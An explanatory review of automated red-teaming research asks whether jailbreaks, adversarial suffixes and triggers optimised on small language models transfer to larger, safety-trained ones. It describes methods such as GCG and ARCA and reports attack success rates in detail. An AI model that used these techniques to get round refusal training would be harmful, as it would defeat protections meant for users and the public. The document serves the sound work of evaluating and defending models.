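# Do small models predict attacks on large ones? Automated red-teaming and the size of the target

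## What it means to test a small model in place of a large one

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make a language model break its rules or produce harmful output. Developers do it before a release, while they can still fix the problems they find, and outside researchers do it to compare models and defences. The search can take many thousands of attempts, and each attempt costs less on a small model than on a large one. Testers therefore often search on a small model whose weights anyone can download, then draw conclusions about a large model that they have tested little or not at all. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when researchers took trigger phrases they had found on one size of GPT-2 and tried them on a larger size. The conclusion may be about how vulnerable large models are in general, whether a particular prompt still works, or how a large model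 will score, and whether it holds depends a good deal on which of these it is.

### Models and the attacks on them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The models in this field range from one or two billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics processor, to hundreds of billions. Many developers of the strongest models no longer publish the count, so "large" sometimes just means a developer's flagship model.

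A model trained only on bulk text will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then apply safety training, usually further training on human or machine feedback. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes how this often gives the model a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to help anyway, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as fiction. One kind of jailbreak, the adversarial suffix, is a string of tokens, often gibberish, that a program appends to the request and keeps adjusting until the model complies.

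Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that the model follows instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the user of a chat tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attack is in material that an agent (a model working with tools such as a browser or a file system) reads during its task, such as a web page or a retrieved document. Injections test whether the model keeps track of whose instructions count, and there is no reason to assume in advance that this ability changes with size in the same way as the ability to refuse, which jailbreaks test.

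Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how each small change to the prompt would move the model towards the reply they want. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the replies. These terms are older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and the transferability of attacks under predictive systems, a class that includes image classifiers.

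### One model questions another

The experiment that gave automated red-teaming its present form came from DeepMind. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted to find offensive replies from a chatbot without paying people to write the test questions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. An attacker model writes questions.
2. The target model answers them.
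3. A classifier, acting as judge, flags the harmful answers.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted only to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It generated half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) led to a reply that the judge classified as offensive.

The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply. In the most aggressive setting, its questions succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The attacker was mostly exploiting one weakness in one model. A high score from a search on a small model may likewise depend on a quirk that the large model lacks.

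By July 2026, automated attackers had overtaken people on at least some tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's attacker model, also called GPT‑Red, found working prompt injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

In automated red-teaming, a small model can be the attacker, the judge, or the proxy, which is attacked in place of the target. Evidence about one role is a poor guide to the others. Perez and colleagues used a small judge, a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, and found that smaller attackers were also effective. But they sent every question to the full 280-billion-parameter chatbot, so they did not test a small proxy.

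Small judges have a good record. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, trained a judge from Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, in six hours on one graphics processor. Its ranking of jailbreak methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from human labellers, where 1 means the same order. Judging is much easier than acting as a proxy, because a judge reads a reply that the large model has already produced, while a proxy has to produce the reply itself, and whether it does so depends on its own safety training and abilities.

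### Why testers reach for a small model

The simplest reason to test a small model is that it takes less compute. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known program for writing adversarial suffixes, improves a suffix step by step and tries a batch of candidates at each step. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG on models of seven and eight billion parameters for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 128,000 candidates for each finished suffix. Repeating this for hundreds of requests on a model fifty times the size would take far more compute.

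GCG also needs gradients, which the developers of closed commercial models do not provide. Commercial services cap how much a customer can send, which limits even attacks that need only black-box access. An outside tester cannot query a model before its release, and a developer may want a forecast before paying to train the model.

The importance of these reasons depends on who is doing the testing. Perez and colleagues point out that a developer's own red team has access to the model's gradients and can run as many tests as its computing budget allows. A small proxy saves that team money and time. An outsider testing a closed model may be able to use a gradient-based attack only by searching on an open one.

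Opinions differ on how well this works. Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial inputs often transfer from one model to another, especially when the stand-in has learned to make similar predictions. They drew largely on earlier work with image classifiers. Four years later, considering much stronger targets, Wallace and colleagues wrote that attacks built by this kind of token-by-token optimisation often have difficulty transferring to new models. Both statements concern individual prompts and don't address whether a small model's overall score predicts a large model's.

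### What the rates measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the judge says that the attack worked. The "or" hides a real difference. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate over test cases: so many prompts sent, so many successes. Nguyen and colleagues give the other common version, in which the tester makes up to K attempts at each request and counts the request as a success if any of them works:

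ASR = (requests with at least one successful reply) ÷ (all requests)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading here, because the rate is the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Making more attempts is also enough to raise it. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. So if a tester gives the small model 90 attempts per request and the expensive large model only one, the small model will look far weaker even when the two are equally robust.

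An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the judge as on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and scored the replies in several ways. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that the reply contained no refusal phrases, and in 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were.

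Some models also comply with harmful requests that nobody has disguised. The ASR gain corrects for this by subtracting the success rate of the same requests without the attack. The correction can reverse an ordering, as it does in Nguyen and colleagues' figures for GCG with the language model as judge:

| Target model | ASR with GCG | ASR without attack | ASR gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 18% | 0% | 18 points |
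| Vicuna-7B | 34% | 24% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 0% | 28 points |

Vicuna has the highest success rate but the smallest gain, because about a quarter of the requests succeeded without an attack. The test set had only 50 requests, so a ten-point difference is five requests and the exact gaps are not precise. A high success rate without an attack can also result from a flawed test set. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an evaluation in which 31% to 52% of the unaltered requests succeeded, depending on the model, and found that some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocent, such as one for tips on adult dating apps.

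Another measure, the transfer rate, applies when a tester finds or optimises prompts on one model, the source, and then tries them on another, the target. It is the share of prompts successful on the source that also succeed on the target. Importantly, it excludes every prompt that failed on the source.

Three collections supply most of the harmful requests in this literature:

- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has about 500 harmful instructions and a companion set of 500 harmful strings.
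- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, some involving images or long contexts, and a standard procedure for scoring attacks on them.
- StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden questions and a judge that scores how useful the answer would be to someone with bad intentions.

### Three questions and an example

"Does the small model tell us about the large one?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own experiment.

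1. Does attack success change with the size of the target? To find out, a tester runs the same attack method, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, on models of different sizes.
2. Does a given prompt carry over? This takes the very same prompts on both models, and the transfer rate is the natural measure.
3. Does the proxy's score predict the target's score, or at least its rank among other targets? One small model and one large model cannot settle this, because a single pair of scores fits any rule. The tester needs many pairs, and then checks whether the large models whose proxies scored badly also score badly themselves.

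An invented example shows how far the answers can come apart. Suppose a tester has 200 attack prompts and tries all of them on a small model and on a large one, with these results:

| | Succeeds on large model | Fails on large model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on small model | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Fails on small model | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 50% on the small model and 27.5% on the large one, so the large model is harder to attack with these prompts. Of the 100 prompts that worked on the small model, 30 also work on the large one, a transfer rate of 30%.

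The small model's result is a poor prediction, though. Attacks succeed on it nearly twice as often as on the large model. It is also a poor guide to which prompts are dangerous. Of the 55 attacks that work on the large model, 25 had failed on the small one, so a tester who kept only the small model's successes would have discarded them. The 30 hits are only slightly better than chance, since 100 prompts drawn at random from the 200 would include 27 or 28 that work on the large model, on average. A prompt that works on the small model has a 30% chance of working on the large one, compared with 25% for a prompt that fails on the small model. The correlation between the two sets of outcomes is about 0.06, where 0 means no linear relation.

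Two models can also have the same attack success rate (ASR) even if no attacks transfer from one to the other. Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, 100 succeed on the small model and only the other 100 succeed on the large one. Both models have an ASR of 50%, but the transfer rate is zero. A tester who compared only the ASRs would wrongly conclude that the small model was a perfect proxy.

The attacks that the small model misses matter more to a developer than to an attacker. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and in the first version of the example the small model supplies 30. A developer who wants to repair the large model needs to know about the 25 that the small model missed. An experiment that tests only the small model's successes on the large model won't reveal them, because it fills in the top row of the table and leaves the second row blank. It can show that attacks transfer,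 but not how many the small model missed or whether it did better than chance.

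## GPT-2 as the stand-in: trigger phrases tried on larger GPT-2 and on GPT-3

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in several sizes in 2019, continues whatever text it receives and was not trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. Two experiments used it as a proxy for a larger model. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a trigger phrase on the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, and tried it on the 345-million version. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried prompts from the 762-million version on a model in the GPT-3 series. Both teams tested the larger model only with prompts that had worked on the smaller one.

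### A phrase from the smallest GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues were after a universal trigger, a short string of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen kind of output whatever text follows it. For GPT-2 they chose racist text. They wrote thirty racist statements of about ten tokens each, and a program then searched for six tokens that would make GPT-2 assign those statements a high probability. The search goes roughly as follows:

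1. Begin with six copies of "a".
2. Compute a loss, which falls as the racist statements become more probable, and the gradient of that loss with respect to each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model).
3. For one position in the phrase, estimate how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary took that place.
4. Run the model on the 100 most promising candidates, keep the best, and go on to the next position.
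5. Repeat until the phrase stops improving.

The estimate in step 3 is

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and the candidate, and ∇L is the gradient. One gradient and a dot product per token thus replace tens of thousands of runs of the model. The estimate is a straight-line approximation, though, and swapping a token is a big jump, so the program still has to check the best candidates by running them.

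The resulting phrase is mostly nonsense and ends with the name of a racial group. The team drew 100 samples from the 117-million-parameter model with the phrase as the only input, labelled them by hand, and found explicit racism in 63%. To check whether the group's name alone caused this, they drew another 100 samples with that single word as the input, and only 2% were explicitly racist. The full phrase therefore raised the attack success rate by about 61 percentage points. It still produced vile output when they swapped in the name of another group.

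On the 345-million-parameter model, the same phrase led to explicit racism in 58 of 100 samples, in more fluent prose. The five-point drop isn't evidence of a real difference by itself, since the standard error of the difference is about seven points. The labels are also a bit rough. The published shares for the small model's four categories add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong, and the authors call the labelling highly subjective.

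They report no single-word control for the larger model, but its toxicity rate would probably have been low. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) sampled 80,000 sentences from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without a prompt and found a base rate of toxic text under 1%. Unprompted sentences differ from long samples that start from a group's name, but background toxicity is a poor explanation for 58%, so the phrase almost certainly did carry over.

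However, the 100 samples test only one phrase. They show how reliably it works on the larger model, but not how often phrases found on the small model work there. To measure that, a tester would need to try many phrases and calculate the share that transfer. The larger model was also only about three times the size of the smaller one, and both came from the same developer.

The same paper has a better-controlled transfer test, on an older kind of model that answers a question by picking out a few words from a paragraph. Here the trigger contains the wrong answer that the attacker wants, surrounded by other tokens that the program has optimised on a model called BiDAF. The team also tried the wrong answer alone. For questions beginning with "when", the results were:

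| Model | Full trigger | Wrong answer alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (source) | 44.0% | 28.6% | 15.4 points |
| QANet | 20.8% | 19.2% | 1.6 points |
| BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | 31.4% | 26.5% | 4.9 points |
| Character-level BiDAF | 18.0% | 7.7% | 10.3 points |

The control shows that the optimised tokens contributed almost nothing to the 20.8% on QANet, which would otherwise look like respectable transfer. On "why" questions, by contrast, the trigger did better on the ELMo model (49.7%) than on the model it came from (31.6%), and the wrong answer alone scored only 12.9%. Deleting some of the trigger's tokens raised the ELMo figure to 72.9%, so the search had fitted part of the trigger to quirks of the source model.

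### ARCA and the step to GPT-3

The trigger search needs examples of the bad output in advance. Jones and colleagues wanted to find bad behaviour that nobody had written down, for instance a harmless-looking prompt about a celebrity that GPT-2 completes with abuse. Their program, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), therefore changes the prompt and the output together. It looks for a pair that maximises

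φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where x is the prompt, o is the output, φ scores how well the pair fits the tester's description, and p(o | x) is the probability that the model gives to that output after that prompt. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Without that term the program could simply write down something abusive that the model would never produce.

ARCA changes one token at a time and holds the rest fixed. It ranks candidate tokens by a score with two parts. The first is the probability of the new token given everything before it, which a single run of the model gives exactly. ARCA estimates the second from gradients averaged over several randomly chosen tokens, then computes the true score for the 32 best candidates. The exact part matters because the gradient for an output token carries no information about whether the model would have produced that token, and for the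 last output token the gradient is zero. In the ARCA paper's tests, ARCA reliably found harmless prompts with toxic completions, while AutoPrompt, an older method that relies on the gradient alone, never found one.

The test on GPT-3 used a simpler set-up with a fixed output. From CivilComments, a collection of reader comments on news articles, the team took two-token comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. ARCA then searched for a three-token prompt that the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 would complete with exactly that comment. The team gave 100 of these prompts to GPT-3, which produced the same comment for 4% of them and the same first token for 50%. The team judged 21% of GPT-3's outputs to be toxic.

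All 100 prompts had worked on GPT-2, so these are transfer rates, but they don't all use the same standard. The rate is 4% if success means reproducing the chosen comment, as it did on GPT-2. The 21% rate counts any toxic output, and with 100 prompts its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 30%. Outputs were judged by "manual inspection", with no stated definition of toxic, number of readers or check on whether they agreed.

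A bigger problem is that nobody measured a baseline for how often GPT-3 produced toxic text after similar prompts that had not come from the search. The prompts did not have to be harmless, and most of the ten randomly chosen GPT-2 prompts printed in the paper contain a swear word, a slur or an insult. Models tend to continue toxic text with more toxic text. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), toxic prompts drew toxic responses from models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 with probabilities above 98%, without any optimisation. That study used different prompts and a different judge, but its results make it plausible that three rude words would sometimes have been enough for GPT-3 too.

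The published figures don't show how much of the 21% is real transfer, because unoptimised rude prompts might also have led to toxic output. If they did so 20% of the time, the search on GPT-2 added almost nothing, but if they did so 2% of the time, most of the 21% is real transfer. Decent controls would have been the same prompts with their tokens shuffled, or equally rude prompts that had failed on GPT-2.

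The 50% agreement on the first token also needs a baseline, because any two competent models will often continue a text in the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, ARCA found that GPT-2 completes "winners and" with "losers" and "imposed the" with "death penalty". Another model would presumably do the same because these are common English phrases, so agreement on such prompts wouldn't show that it shares a weakness with GPT-2.

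### Which GPT-3 it was

Jones and colleagues call their target the "davinci-002 version of GPT-3" and don't describe its training. OpenAI later used the name davinci-002 for a different model, which did not yet exist when the ARCA paper came out in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that new base model in July 2023 and promised early access in the following weeks. Its documentation page, OpenAI's *davinci-002*, describes it as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models.

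The target was therefore probably text-davinci-002, an older model with nearly the same name. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post that draws on OpenAI's description, OpenAI made that model by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model was trained to imitate demonstrations written by people and model outputs that human labellers had given the top rating.

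If that identification is right, the target had been tuned for quality, which makes the 21% a little more interesting than a result between two untuned models. But training a model to imitate good answers is different from training it to refuse. Even supervised safety training can offer little protection. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models with no other safety training were extremely susceptible to adversarial triggers.

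### No refusal to get past

For a safety-trained model, the chance of a harmful reply splits into two factors:

P(harmful reply) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful reply, given no refusal)

GPT-2 practically never refuses, whatever the prompt. A search on GPT-2 can therefore only raise the chance of abuse when a model doesn't refuse, by finding text that tends to precede abuse in its training data. The search doesn't favour phrases that would also stop a model from refusing. If, hypothetically, a phrase leads to racist text 58% of the time when a model doesn't refuse, and a safety-trained model refuses 98% of the time, the attack succeeds on that model about 1% of the time, which can't be predicted from the 58% alone.

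Chat models add an obstacle of their own. As Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out, the chat software inserts special tokens after the user's message, so the attacker no longer controls the text just before the reply. They ran ARCA in this format on three models, optimising afresh on each, so this was not a test of transfer. The aim was to produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens, and the attacker could alter up to thirty tokens, either before or after the question:

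| Model | ASR, tokens before the question | ASR, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% |

The LLaMA model tested here had no explicit safety training, while Vicuna is a version of LLaMA trained further to discourage toxic output. When the tokens come after the question, the attack's success rate is 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. When they come before it, the attack hardly works on either model, so safety training can't explain every low number in the table. GPT-2's scores would have predicted Vicuna's very poorly, even with a search tailored to each model.

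Carlini and colleagues showed why the low scores on Vicuna didn't mean that it was safe. They built test cases on GPT-2 for which brute force had already found a working prompt, then ran ARCA on them. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases, and only 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. A search that misses most of the solutions known to exist can't show that a model is robust. About a month later, the adversarial suffixes in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* elicited harmful behaviour from Vicuna in 99 of 100 cases.

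Those test cases are a sound use of GPT-2 as a stand-in. Brute force took too much compute on bigger models, so the team used GPT-2 and argued that an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. That reasoning applies only to failures, and to attack methods rather than particular prompts. An attack that succeeds on GPT-2 may still fail on a model that refuses.

A search on GPT-2 is also unlikely to find attacks that exploit instruction following, because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced much less toxic text than GPT-3 models without instruction training, with a toxicity probability below 32% on ordinary task prompts. Some jailbreaking system prompts, such as an instruction to play an offensive robot, raised this to as much as 100%. These prompts work because the models follow instructions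 well.

### What the transfer does show

The two GPT-2 results are evidence that models trained on similar text learn similar associations, and that adding parameters doesn't remove them. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this by training a private model on data like the target's and searching for trigger phrases on that model. They note that they only attacked models trained on the same dataset.

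Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, tried the 2019 phrase on OPT-350M, a model from another developer that also has no safety training. The phrase produced racist text there too, but they give no success rate. Only 6 of the 24 orderings of its words gave coherent racist output, and in 5 of those the group's name came last. When they replaced the name with each of 100 random English words, only 5 led to problematic text. The name alone did not trigger such text either, as in the original control. A plausible reading is that the nonsense words shift the model towards a hateful register and the name supplies the subject.

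Training data may not be the whole explanation, since Subhash and colleagues saw the transfer among models that use the same tokenisation algorithm, and a phrase made of odd word fragments could easily depend on how a model splits text. None of these experiments changed the training data while keeping the tokeniser fixed, or the reverse. *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, by Heidenreich and Williams, gives some indirect support for the role of data. They built triggers to steer GPT-2's topic and stance on four controversial subjects, and the triggers for niche subjects tended to be weaker, as one would expect if a trigger can only call up kinds of text that were common in the model's training data.

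### Is there a direct test on a safety-trained model?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment, even in 2025 or 2026, that optimised prompts on GPT-2 and then tested them on a model trained to refuse. Some later researchers use GPT-2 as an attacker model instead. The closest older evidence is in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which found that some deliberately toxic prompts from earlier studies no longer drew harmful responses from ChatGPT. This suggests poor transfer, but it doesn't measure how often prompts optimised on GPT-2 transfer.

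*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used a far better proxy than GPT-2. The researchers optimised adversarial suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter chat model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models, counting only cases in which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. Suffixes written for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both these and suffixes meant to work across tasks succeeded less than 2% of the time. The suffixes meant to work across tasks did somewhat better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7%.

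These were prompt injections, so we can't assume the figures hold for racist text or jailbreaks. But Qwen3-4B is a modern model that follows instructions and uses the chat format, and its suffixes still failed almost completely on most models outside its family. A phrase found using GPT-2 would come from a model even less like those targets.

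## Suffixes optimised on Vicuna: the transfer claim of 2023 and its retest

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues took the step that the GPT-2 experiments had left out. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they optimised adversarial suffixes on open chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which refuse many harmful requests, and then tried the same suffixes on commercial chatbots. Some of them worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the belief spread that a suffix found on one model would break almost any other. Nine months later Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on a wider set of open models. On several of them the suffixes had no effect at all. (A later version of their paper has the title *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, so the two titles are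 one piece of evidence.)

### How greedy coordinate gradient works

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou's team introduced, writes suffixes of about twenty tokens. It aims only at the start of the reply, which should agree to the request and restate it, along the lines of "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. The program tries to minimise

L(suffix) = −log p(agreeing opening | request, suffix)

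so the loss falls as that opening becomes more probable. The bet is that a model that has begun by agreeing will carry on and deliver. The opening has to restate the request because a bare "Sure" would also reward suffixes that change the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead.

GCG's search is close to the 2019 trigger search on GPT-2. Both use gradients to find promising token swaps, run the model on those swaps and keep the best. The 2019 search and AutoPrompt, the older method that did badly in the ARCA tests, consider one position at a time, while GCG considers every position at every step. It shortlists 256 replacement tokens for each position, then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from all the shortlists and tests those. This made a large difference for the same number of model runs. When the aim was to make Vicuna-7B output one exact harmful string, GCG succeeded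 for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%.

To get one suffix that works for many requests, the program adds up the losses for several requests and looks for swaps that lower the total. It starts with one request and adds the next once the suffix works on all the current ones. A tester can also add losses from other models, provided that all the models split text into the same tokens. The tester hopes that a suffix that works on several models exploits something they share.

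### Three suffixes and five commercial models

The transfer test used very few suffixes. Zou and colleagues ran GCG twice on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and once on those two plus the 7B and 13B versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each run used 25 harmful requests and lasted 500 steps, and the team kept the suffix with the lowest loss. They then tried the three suffixes on 388 other requests:

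| What the tester sent | Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | none | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, asking for a reply that starts "Sure, here's" | none | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two single suffixes | Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One single suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
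| Three suffixes joined into one | both sets | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four suffixes above works | both sets | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The rows for single suffixes come closest to measuring whether a prompt transfers. The better Vicuna suffix raises ASR by 32.5 points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4, which is real transfer. PaLM-2's 31.7% is not comparable because the team sampled eight replies per request from that model and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The rate for a single reply could be as low as 4%.

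The last two rows use more than one suffix. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often responded to the long string of nonsense by asking what the user meant. The paper takes its headline figures from the bottom row (elsewhere it gives them as 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4). That row gives the attacker four attempts, so it overstates how well any one suffix transfers.

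The suffixes also tended to succeed on the same requests. The three GPT-4 success rates were 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If those successes were independent, at least one of the three suffixes would work on about 65% of requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix included. Some requests are apparently easier to get past a model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in four small models, where many different suffixes worked on certain requests.

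With 388 requests, the sampling error on each rate is only a few percentage points. However, three suffixes can show that transfer happens but are too few to estimate reliably how often a new GCG run would produce a suffix that transfers.

The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pythia-12B, but so did simply asking the model to begin with "Sure, here's", so that result doesn't show that the suffixes helped. On the other open models, the suffixes beat the simple request by a wide margin.

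During the run on four models, the team repeatedly tested the suffix on black-box models. Its success there rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. The suffix was overfitting to the source models. The suffix with the lowest loss on the proxy, which is the one the team kept, may therefore not be the best one for the target.

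### Was Vicuna a special case?

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain their success on GPT-3.5, because attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and a copy distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs) than between independent models. If they were right, Vicuna was an unusually good proxy for one family of targets, and its results are weak evidence about small models in general.

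The table supports this only in part. Vicuna's suffixes had very little effect on either Claude model, as the explanation predicts. But the better single suffix worked as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, the model Vicuna imitates, and the rates for those two differ widely mainly in the rows that include the joined suffix. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, though that comparison uses only one new suffix. The Claude figures are hard to interpret because a separate content filter seemed to screen messages in Claude's chat interface before they reached the model.

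The paper mentions the obvious experiment of distilling other commercial models and testing whether attacks on the copies transfer to the originals. The team tried LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs as a source of attacks, and these gave the highest average transfer of the sources they compared. But that average covers a set of black-box targets, so it doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

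### The retest on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues kept GCG but changed most of the measurement around it:

| | Zou's team, 2023 | Meade's team, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | Three in all | Three for each set of source models |
| Main figures | Best suffix, or any that works | Mean over three suffixes |
| Measure | ASR | ASR gain, with negative values set to zero |
| Judge | Looks for refusal phrases | Llama-Guard, a model that labels replies harmful or harmless |
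| Requests | 388 that the search had not used | The 25 that the search had used |

A suffix should do best on the requests it was fitted to, so testing it on those requests favours the attack and makes a failure stronger evidence against it. The team drew the 25 requests from a curated subset of AdvBench because the full set is repetitive, with 25 instructions that contain the word "bomb".

The thirteen targets had between 2 and 13 billion parameters. Suffixes optimised on the same source models as in 2023 transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. Those three models had given no harmful replies to these requests without a suffix, so a gain of zero means that the suffixes produced none.

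To test whether transfer had been inconsistent because Vicuna and Guanaco were too easy to attack, the team optimised new suffixes on the six models with the most thorough safety training, including the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. These suffixes didn't transfer consistently either. Those optimised on the 7B version of Llama-2-Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa.

Only the failure to transfer from 7B to 13B is very informative, though. When the team ran GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat and tested the suffixes on that same model, the mean gain was only 4 points. Two of the three suffixes had not worked on any request, so they had no success to transfer, and the third must have worked on 3 of the 25. Transfer from 7B to 13B is also what matters to someone who wants to save compute by testing on the smaller model.

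The Llama 2 result contrasts sharply with the one for Vicuna, where Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on the 7B version nearly always worked on larger versions. Belonging to the same family is therefore not enough to make a small model a good source of attacks on a larger one. Two sizes of Llama 2 are too few to show whether size itself made the difference, and finding out would take GCG runs on many sizes.

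Some of the disagreement between the two papers comes from how they summarise several runs. Meade's team repeated one of the 2023 experiments, in which GCG attacks the same model that it searches on, and used the old refusal-phrase judge:

| Model and requests | 2023 result | Retest, best of three | Retest, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, requests used in the search | 100% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
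| Vicuna-7B, new requests | 98% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests used in the search | 88% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, new requests | 84% | 59.7% | 38.0% |

The best run is mostly close to the 2023 figure, while the mean can be far below it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation across the three runs was 30 points for the requests used in the search. An attacker can run GCG several times and keep the best result, so the best run is a reasonable guide to the threat. Somebody using GCG to compare two models needs the mean of many runs, because a single run on each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

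### Preference training and learning from examples

Llama-2-Chat, Gemma and Starling had been through preference training, in which people or another model compare alternative answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The other models had learned to refuse, if at all, only by imitating examples of good answers. Meade and colleagues found this second group much easier to attack, both with suffixes from other models and with suffixes optimised directly on them.

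To look at this more closely, the team fine-tuned some models of their own from the untuned Llama-2-7B. One, DistilLlama2-7B, imitated the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Another, Saferpaca-7B, learned from a general instruction set with 2,000 safety examples mixed in. They also included Vicuna-7B, which is an imitation model too. These are the average shares of harmful replies on five sets of requests, with no attack:

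| Model | Safety training | Harmful replies without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Preferences | 0.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Examples only | 0.2% |
| Starling-7B-beta | Preferences | 1.0% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Examples only | 2.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | Examples only | 12.0% |

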